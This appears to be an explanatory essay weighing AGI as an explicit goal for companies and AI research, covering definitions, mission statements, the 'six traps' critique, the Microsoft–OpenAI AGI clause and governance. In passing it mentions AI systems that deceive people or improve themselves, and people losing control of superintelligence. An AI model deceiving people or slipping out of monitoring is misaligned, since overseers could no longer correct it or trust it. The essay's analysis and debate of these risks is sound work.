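# Should artificial general intelligence be an explicit goal? The case for it, and the critique that it makes governance secondary

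## What does it mean to make AGI an explicit goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. AI researchers have aimed for something like it since the 1950s, and some companies now say they exist to build it or make sure it turns out well. The best-known statement of this kind comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". OpenAI (2026) repeated those words in June at the top of its public policy agenda.

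An organisation makes AGI an explicit goal when it states, in public or in a legal document, that its purpose is to build AGI or bring it about well. A research field can also have this goal if its members treat AGI as what their work should lead to.

### Definitions of AGI

People use "AGI" in several senses, so what a company promises by making it a goal depends on which sense it means. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists about twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas. The earliest that uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is Gubrud's from 1997, which describes systems that could replace human brains in industrial and military work, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

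The definition that matters most for company missions is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, counts for little under this definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) therefore groups it with other definitions centred on economic value, such as Nilsson's 2005 "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

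In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold, borrowing the idea from the levels used to grade self-driving cars. Its two axes are performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. They excluded physical tasks, but other writers include them. In one well-known test, a machine must walk into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee.

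François Chollet, who designed a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, instead defines AGI as a system that efficiently picks up new skills and solves problems nobody designed or trained it to solve. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but fail Chollet's if its makers had trained it separately for each of thousands of jobs. Another system could learn new puzzles quickly but be too unreliable to do a job.

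OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. On its *About* page, it defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In the description attached to its home page in October 2026, it used a looser wording still, "a system that can solve human-level problems".

These differences affect when any promise that takes effect "at AGI" or "near AGI" would fall due. According to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive told an audience in Abu Dhabi on 2 November that within a year AI had gone from trailing the best scientists to being "mostly smarter than them", and that it could do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs. He was describing his own industry's products, which is a reason to discount the claim. If he is right, AGI as the *About* page defines it would be very close or already here, but AGI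 as the Charter defines it would still be some way off, because doing many parts of a job falls short of doing the job. A commercial definition could push the date back further. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives only when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Whether so contested a term can guide research at all is a separate question.

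### Superintelligence and other basic terms

The usual definition of superintelligence, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, had earlier distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. A machine at the lowest level is at least as intelligent as an average person, one at the next is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and one at the highest exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

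People who state an AGI goal often shift to a higher rung of this ladder. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts how the investor Masayoshi Son, standing beside President Trump in January 2025 to announce the Stargate data centres, promised AGI "very, very soon" and then named superintelligence as what comes after. An argument for building a system as able as a good professional does not automatically justify building one that no professional can follow.

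Capability means what an AI system can do, whether or not that is safe or wanted. Safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out whether they do. Capability work and safety research often overlap, because judging how dangerous a system is requires knowing what it can do. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for common industry standards covers both. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. It also wants the first safety threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

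A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model may be ordinary a year later.

Governance covers the rules, institutions and decision rights that determine whether anyone may build and use AI, who may do so, and how. It happens both inside companies and outside them, through legislation, regulators and courts. Within OpenAI, for example, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI made a governance decision about frontier models by itself when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work.

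### Three separate questions

People debating AGI goals often conflate three questions that can be answered separately: whether anyone should build AGI, whether an organisation should name AGI as its purpose, and whether rules should be in place before anyone builds it.

Whether anyone should build AGI depends on what it would do for people and to them, and the answer need not be a plain yes or no. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give a conditional yes. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI but add, in a line that Anews quotes, that they would give up superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of what happens to them.

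Naming AGI as a company's purpose can affect whom the company hires, how it explains its spending to investors and which side wins an internal argument. Someone may be confident that AGI would be good for the world and still not want it to be a company's purpose, because such a company would find it hard to judge fairly when to stop. Conversely, someone who would prefer that nobody built AGI, but expects somebody to try, may want the builders to commit in writing to benefiting everyone, so that outsiders can hold them to it.

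The question about rules is whether they come before development or after it has begun. Several company leaders now accept some version of "safeguards before the next step". OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold, and in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* it argues that shared standards would keep cautious developers from losing ground. On the same day, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, went further and called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, as reported in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. A law would bind developers in a way that standards they agree among themselves would not, but both proposals attach conditions to development that is already under way.

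Critics want public deliberation to come before AGI is adopted as a goal. Eryk Salvaggio, who co-wrote *Stop treating 'AGI'*, told Hendrix that faith in AGI can serve "as a substitute for real political deliberation". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, may illustrate his concern. Altman writes that democratic processes, and not AI laboratories alone, should settle key decisions about AI. He also expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. Yet the same text already sets the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. Democratic processes could still have a large say in how that happens, but much less in whether it should.

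Keeping the questions separate also makes weak arguments easier to spot. The hope that AGI will speed up medicine is a reason to build it, but doesn't support founding a company for that purpose. Even a good record of keeping to its mission isn't evidence that the AGI a company is trying to build is worth building.

### Building AGI and ensuring that it benefits humanity

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity, so building AGI would not be enough to fulfill it, and OpenAI could in principle fulfill it without building AGI itself. In its Charter, OpenAI says it will attempt to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it.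 A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

In all of these cases, however, somebody builds AGI. On the Charter's terms, OpenAI fulfils its mission only if AGI exists and does good. It could not complete that mission if governments agreed never to build AGI, or if people did very well with narrower systems instead.

One could read the sentence more loosely, to mean that if AGI comes, it should benefit everyone. OpenAI could then honour its mission by helping to prevent AGI. The company's other statements make this reading hard to defend. When it set up its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, it said that it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". Its *About* page says, "We are building safe and beneficial AGI". In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI recalls rephrasing its mission around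 "ensure" in the same passage as it recalls estimating that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. The word "ensure" adds a duty about who benefits, but the mission still assumes that AGI will arrive.

### What leading companies say they are for

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared the missions of three leading companies and found that all of them promise to benefit humanity. Only OpenAI's mission names AGI. Anthropic states its purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

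| Company | Stated purpose | Date of wording | Names AGI? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | June 2026 | Yes | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | To build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | October 2025 | No | Lévesque |
| Anthropic | The responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity | October 2026 | No | Anthropic |

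The statements also differ in legal standing. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation, and Google DeepMind's sentence is a description on a website.

A company can leave AGI out of its purpose and still work towards very general systems. In 2022 DeepMind described its long-term aim as solving intelligence by developing "more general and capable problem-solving systems", which it called AGI. Its researchers published their levels of AGI the following year. Hendrix noted in 2025 that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's filings instead describe an era of "transformative AI" with potentially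 decisive influence over human affairs. Anthropic's plans are still ambitious. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Euronews (2026) observed that even OpenAI gives AGI a smaller place in its April principles than in its Charter.

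So whether a company uses the term "AGI" is a poor guide to what it is building. Anthropic and Google DeepMind largely avoid the objection that the term is vague, but the objection to organising a company around ever more general and capable systems applies to them as much as to OpenAI.

Critics argue that an organisation which makes AGI its purpose has already decided that AGI should exist, so it will put its effort into capability and leave governance until later. Defenders answer that AGI is coming whether or not any one organisation pursues it, and that those who want it to go well must work at the frontier because, in the Charter's words, "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

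## Is AGI a good goal for AI research?

The argument here is about what AI researchers and their funders should choose to work towards, since a research field has no charter that could set AGI as its purpose.

### The case for a shared goal

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position: Levels of AGI* that many AI researchers already have human-level intelligence as a "north-star goal", whether or not they say so. They trace the goal to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and want researchers to define it precisely. With shared definitions, researchers could compare models, companies could assess the risks at each stage, and regulators would have clear criteria. Without them, people working on language, vision and planning may each measure progress differently.

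A big aim also attracts people and money. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that its research needed a lot of capital and that building a product to pay for it would mean changing focus. It chose instead to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Even a critic like Salvaggio (2025) accepts, in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, that investment in such companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI. He responds to the claim that AGI inspires scientists by saying that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems for them to work on. That is true, but it doesn't show that those problems would attract as much money.

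Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) expect AGI to speed up scientific discovery and raise productivity. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, lists universal assistants, personalised learning and powerful new scientific tools among the uses they foresee.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, explains the reasoning behind such hopes but ends up disputing it. He calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire other capacities. People have used theirs to eradicate smallpox and raise the average lifespan from about 30 years to more than 70. A machine with the same capacity could in principle work on any intellectual problem, so its builders wouldn't have to choose between medicine and energy.

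Klotz objects that this evidence covers only a short period and that a generally intelligent species is judging itself. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces extinction risks of its own making. Few people look to AI for that kind of longevity, so the comparison does little to weaken the hopes for medicine. It is harder to dismiss his narrower point that a capacity able to solve almost any problem can also create new ones. Any estimate of AGI's net benefit has to include those new problems.

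The last argument is that if many researchers want to build human-level AI anyway, it is better for them to admit it, because outsiders can then object or ask what precautions they are taking. Morris and colleagues note that some people use "AGI" to mark the point at which extreme risks begin, such as systems that deceive people or improve themselves. A laboratory that described its work only as better search or translation would face fewer questions about such risks. But this openness helps only if outsiders and the laboratory mean roughly the same thing by AGI.

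### The six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is not a good goal for AI research. In a sixteen-author position paper published by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, they describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

People fall into the first, the *illusion of consensus*, when they share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. The paper cites the cognitive scientist Christopher Summerfield, who observed that researchers hope to discover how to build AGI although nobody really knows what one would look like. Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, found an example in a podcast interview between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. The meaning of AGI shifted during the interview from systems that can do basically anything a person can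 do at a computer, to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. The paper objects to contested terms only when nobody notices the disagreement. People also disagree about what privacy is, and that disagreement lets the concept adapt to new technology.

*Supercharging bad science* means that researchers pursuing AGI worsen AI research's existing problems by using vague concepts and poorly designed experiments. In one of the paper's examples, researchers built a model that could link specific objects with a more general visual context and presented this as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether it corresponded to what people do when they imagine something.

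One problem is that AI research mixes engineering with science. An engineer wants to know whether a system works, while a scientist wants to know whether it works for the reason proposed. Salvaggio gives the example of a bridge, which can bear weight without confirming a theory that bridges understand gravity. Researchers also blur exploration with confirmation. A team may try many methods, find one that raises a score, and write up the result as if they had predicted it. If the hypothesis is only that a method brings AGI closer, almost any improvement will seem to support it.

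Researchers who *presume value-neutrality* treat a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical choices. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, write it as a weighted sum:

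Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment in which it might act, V is how well the system does in that environment, and w is the weight of that environment in the total. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at proving theorems and 0.3 at looking after patients, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first system counts as more intelligent, by 0.60 to 0.55. If patient care carries 70% of the weight, the second does, by 0.57 to 0.48. Legg and Hutter set their weights by a mathematical rule that favours simpler environments, regardless of whether anyone needs help in them.

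*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this measure, treating progress in AI as a rise in a system's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score. The report calls social progress very important, but places any attempt to measure it far outside the report's scope. Progress as the report defines it could therefore continue for years without making anyone better off.

In a *goal lottery*, researchers adopt a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, even though it lacks scientific, engineering or social merit. The field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules written by people. Deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips suited to parallel processing happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar lottery in the race for top scores on popular benchmarks, which bring researchers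 money and reputation even when the scores poorly predict how a model will perform in real use.

The name *generality debt* comes from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Researchers incur it when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off scientific, engineering or social decisions. For example, engineers usually test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system that its makers advertise as able to learn and act in any environment has no such conditions. The paper lists eight things that researchers may mean by "general", from the variety of tasks to the variety of data, and criticizes most papers for never specifying which. Salvaggio gives the social example of experts who accept higher energy use now in the hope that AGI will work out how to solve the climate crisis.

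*Normalized exclusion* occurs when a field routinely leaves communities and experts out of setting its goals, and so misses useful ideas. Even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of the largest companies, which gives industry researchers an advantage in deciding what the field works on. Salvaggio adds that labour unions have had little say about AGI, although transforming work is a goal in most accounts of it. The paper also illustrates this trap with a contract between two companies.

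### AGI in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on the meaning of AGI, which OpenAI's Charter defines only loosely.

In December 2024, The Information reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI's systems had to be able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was $100 billion.

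The figure comes from a cap on investors' returns. It makes sense in a contract, because it would keep Microsoft's rights in place until OpenAI's technology could pay off the investors, but it has nothing to do with how well a system thinks. A system that designed cheap cures for rare diseases might never make that much profit, while a very good system for selling advertisements might. The definition also requires only the *ability* to generate the profits, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify that before most of the money had arrived. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that an emphasis on profit will lead to the most useful products, especially for minority groups who had no part in choosing it.

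In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence until 2032. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause is dead.

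The companies haven't said that they dropped the clause because AGI was too hard to define, and they may have had other commercial reasons. But they had good lawyers and strong reasons to agree on a definition, and they still tried a profit figure, then a panel, and ended up with fixed dates. This is good evidence that AGI makes a poor trigger for a legal obligation. It is weaker evidence against AGI as a research goal, because people can work towards a goal for years without agreeing on when they will have reached it.

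### Would better definitions fix the problem?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider one reply to their argument, the "alternative view" that AGI is a good north star and that researchers can avoid the traps by defining it better.

Their main example is the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues. A system counts as "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Morris and colleagues then place rival definitions on the scale. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI meant the lowest level, "Emerging". Legg's definition fits "Competent", and OpenAI's is closer to "Virtuoso". Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which level they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this approach avoids the illusion of consensus, and admit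 they can't rule out other ways of keeping AGI as a goal while fixing its problems.

They nevertheless reject the alternative view for three reasons. One is that it conflicts with their own recommendations. They want the field to have many goals, all specific, whereas people often embrace AGI because they want a single, large vision for the whole field. This argument will persuade only readers who already accept the recommendations. A supporter of AGI could reply that a field can have a distant common aim and many specific projects at once, as medicine does.

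Their second reason is hype. They argue that "intelligence" and "generality" carry such strong associations that no definition will stop people from reading utopias or disasters into AGI and using them to demand more power and resources. This is their best reply, because it doesn't depend on how good the definition is. Morris and colleagues published their levels in 2023, the same year Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI by a threshold of $100 billion in profits.

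The third reason is that technology should support and benefit people. The authors say this should be the field's overarching goal if it must have one, and researchers have established ways to test whether a tool meets its users' needs. But people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal could create an illusion of consensus too. The authors want the disagreement to go through democratic deliberation, with people able to hold the decision-makers to account. Because this proposal is about who decides, a field could apply it to AGI as well.

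Google DeepMind has since attempted a more detailed definition. Burnell and colleagues admit that vagueness about AGI encourages subjective claims and could hinder responsible governance. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions it hasn't seen, and an independent party would audit the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks. The resulting profile would show what share of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

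This would help with several of the traps. It would reveal when a system reasoned brilliantly but learned poorly, and make it harder for a company to present any new result as a step towards AGI. However, the paper acknowledges that good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It also leaves out "propensities", such as a system's willingness to take risks, although it describes them as critical for deployment decisions.

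The two Google DeepMind papers also define "human level" differently. The 2023 paper compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The 2026 paper uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which may be a much lower bar for specialised tasks. Legg and Morris co-wrote both papers, so even people who work closely together on the question haven't settled on one standard.

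Dropping AGI as a goal would not by itself remove the traps. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI talk *aggravates* them, and many of their examples come from elsewhere in machine learning. Researchers also mistake exploration for confirmation in papers unrelated to AGI. Benchmark-chasing, the gap in computing power and the exclusion of people whom AI systems affect would all continue. Measures of fairness or human intelligence can hide value judgements just as well as measures of AGI.

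Generality debt is different, because generality is what distinguishes AGI from other AI. Companies that sell general-purpose models have some of this debt even if they never mention AGI, but a field that pursues generality for its own sake has little reason ever to eliminate it. The illusion of consensus is also worse for AGI than for most contested terms. Fairness researchers now generally know that definitions of fairness conflict, whereas AGI sounds like a definite event that companies and governments can plan for. The case against AGI as a research goal is strongest on these two points. On the other four, the paper shows that the problems are real and gives plausible reasons why AGI makes them worse, but it doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't.

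### One intelligence or many?

An older argument about whether there is a single thing to define underlies the argument about definitions. Oldenburg and colleagues call the two sides realists and pluralists, and argue that AI researchers often take a side without realising it.

Realists hold that one universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes this, since adding up scores from different environments only makes sense if the environments are comparable. Pluralists see intelligence as a collection of different capacities, each suited to particular circumstances. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. A realist would say that ants and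 people solve the same problem, path planning, in different ways, while a pluralist would reply that path planning is our description of what the ant does and not a problem the ant has.

As AI companies build larger models, performance improves smoothly across many tasks, and the two sides interpret this differently. Realists see it as convergence on general intelligence, and in 2023 one group of researchers suggested that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could reasonably count as an early version of AGI. Pluralists see a system that has picked up enough statistical patterns to do well on our tests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes an engineer's joke that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The disagreement extends to policy, where realists tend to favour rules based on a system's capabilities and pluralists favour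 rules for each use, as in the EU's AI Act.

If the realists are right, better definitions should gradually converge, and AGI is a natural target. On the pluralist view, every definition of AGI selects abilities that somebody considered important, and the field should argue openly about the selection. Pluralism alone doesn't make AGI a bad goal, since medicine aims at health, which isn't a single quantity either. But pluralism has a drawback that Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If any strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. And if we can't compare a machine's abilities with our own, it becomes harder to tell when the machine is dangerous.

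Researchers can also hold a middle position. Google DeepMind's profiles look like an example, since they score each faculty separately, as a pluralist would want, but measure every system against the same human scale.

### What AI researchers prefer

Critics of AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. Salvaggio reports that 77% of respondents cared more about building AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than about pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23% put AGI first. In the same survey, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

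AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, so the laboratories that pursue AGI had fairly little representation. Just over half of the respondents were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI, where AAAI warned of self-selection. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 77% figure is based on between 150 and 260 people.

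The wording matters more than the numbers because almost nobody opposes an *acceptable* balance of risk and benefit. Someone who wants AGI could easily choose that option because they put safety first. The result shows that most of these respondents oppose pursuing AGI without regard for the risks, not that 77% think AGI is a bad goal. The 76% figure is about whether one method will work, which is a separate question, and it predates the models of 2026.

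### What the results of 2026 change

The most relevant newer result is from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of François Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, on which people can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes back its moves. The model scored 99.9% in another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

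This supports the criticism that AGI is vague. One model received two very different scores on the same day, and which score measures progress towards AGI depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they concede that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models.

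Its refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with Chollet's criterion, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote. He says we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI. A model could therefore get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still not be AGI, if someone can devise another such test. The standard is clear, but no single benchmark result could meet it. It also differs from the standards in OpenAI's Charter and in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft.

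The same result counts against the idea that pursuing AGI yields little. In 2025 Salvaggio called AGI "a thought exercise rather than a practical research agenda". That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on a test meant to resist memorised answers. The rise also makes the survey respondents' doubts about current methods seem less justified than before.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that they warned about this sort of success, since a high score on puzzles doesn't show that the model is useful in a hospital or a school. They were already sceptical of the earlier ARC benchmarks because such tests encourage a race for top scores. It is also unclear how much the goal of AGI contributed to the gain, because companies that wanted only to sell better software agents would have worked on many of the same skills. Rapid progress makes it less likely that the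 field is chasing something impossible. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main complaint was that a focus on AGI makes it harder to choose good goals, and a benchmark score can't show whether researchers have chosen well.

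## In what sense does an AGI goal put governance second?

Even if AGI were a well-chosen goal, a company could pursue it in a way that gives everyone else too little say. Critics usually press only one part of this argument at a time. In full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation whose purpose is AGI judges its plans largely by whether they bring AGI closer or make it go better.
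2. To have any influence over AGI, it must keep building models about as capable as its rivals' models.
3. Laws, regulators and public votes can delay that work, limit it or forbid it.
4. Unless something outside the organisation prevents it, the organisation will therefore postpone governance, trade it against progress, or settle the important questions itself.
5. AGI would affect everyone, and some of its harms might be impossible to undo, so governance should not come second in any of these ways.
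6. Therefore, no organisation should make AGI its purpose, at least until binding rules are in place.

Companies with AGI goals accept much of this. OpenAI's Charter asserts something close to premise 2. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, makes a point similar to premise 5, that because of the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive".

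Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. A drug company exists to make drugs, and it could sell them sooner if there were no regulator. Few people conclude that it should give up its purpose, because in most countries it can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. So an ambitious goal is compatible with strict governance if the rules already exist and the company can't remove them. AI companies have much more freedom. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

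### Second in time, in rank or in authority

Premise 4 combines three complaints that need different answers.

Governance comes second in time when a company builds a system before the rules for it exist. In a June 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while policy, and especially legislation, "moves very slowly". A company that doesn't wait for the law will therefore usually be ahead of it. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman called the beginning of the era of AGI, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. About a week later, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, though OpenAI had already supported safety laws in several states. Brockman was promoting a product, but if he was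 right, AGI reached the United States before the federal rules that OpenAI itself thinks the country needs.

Governance comes second when a company values it as a means to its goal and sets it aside when it gets in the way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers people there saying "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and wouldn't let the company build it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). One man's recollection doesn't establish company policy, but it illustrates the complaint, since the speakers saw public consent as an obstacle to manage rather than a decision to respect.

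Governance is second in authority when the builder decides what counts as a benefit, how safe is safe enough and when to stop. Karpf makes this complaint about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom, but questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

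A company can put governance second in one of these ways but not in the others. If it campaigned for strict laws years in advance, but only because customers trust regulated products, it would be putting governance first in time but second in rank. A company that never broke its own safety limits but refused to let anyone else set them would be putting governance first in rank while keeping the authority for itself.

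### What the Charter commits OpenAI to

The strongest support for the critique in OpenAI's Charter is the company's statement that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

This commits OpenAI to staying at or near the frontier, which gives it a reason to speed up whenever a rival does. The sentence also includes the causal claim that a company without leading models will have too little influence. If that were false, OpenAI would lose its stated reason for staying at the frontier, because the Charter presents capability as a means of dealing with AGI's effects.

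OpenAI says only that advocacy "alone" is not enough, so critics can't infer that it considers policy work unnecessary or less important than capability. Someone could accept the sentence and still spend as much on policy as on building models. "Advocacy" is also much narrower than governance. It means trying to persuade people, and someone could consistently think that persuasion is not enough and that a binding law must come first. In the next sentence, OpenAI says it will "strive to lead" in areas directly aligned with its mission and expertise, which is less than saying it must be ahead of everyone in everything.

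So the sentence doesn't put governance second in time or in rank, but the Charter leaves both possibilities open. Under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI commits itself to "doing the research required to make AGI safe", but it doesn't promise to wait until that research succeeds. It expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much it publishes. It doesn't say they will also limit its work on capability, except in its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI.

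The Charter gives more support to the complaint about authority. OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another's interests, and the beneficiary can usually sue a trustee who doesn't. Humanity can't sue, and the Charter names nobody to act for it. OpenAI promises to cooperate with "research and policy institutions", but the Charter mentions no law, regulator or public vote that could overrule OpenAI's judgement of what benefits everyone.

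### Aims and constraints

Whether governance ranks second depends on whether a company treats safety as an aim or as a constraint. A company that treats safety as one aim among others can accept a little less of it for a lot more progress, whereas a constraint must hold whatever the company would gain by breaking it.

In an example with invented numbers, a company can choose plan A, which is worth 100 but carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, or plan B, which is worth 70 and carries a 1% risk. If the company treats safety as an aim and gives catastrophe a weight of 500, it multiplies each plan's risk by 500 and subtracts the result from the plan's worth. Plan A then scores 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 75, and plan B scores 70 − 0.01 × 500 = 65. The company chooses the riskier plan, although it has taken the risk into account. It would choose plan B only if the weight were above 750.

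If the company instead has a rule against any plan with a risk above 2%, plan A is out at every price.

| Price of a certain catastrophe | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice by score | Choice with a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75 | 65 | A | B |
| 750 | 62.5 | 62.5 | Either | B |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 | B | B |

The difference matters more as AGI looks more valuable, because the 2% limit stays the same while the price needed to favor plan B rises. If the company comes to believe that plan A is worth 120, the price has to exceed 1,250 before plan B is the better choice. A company that hopes to cure most diseases can justify a good deal of risk this way without being careless or dishonest.

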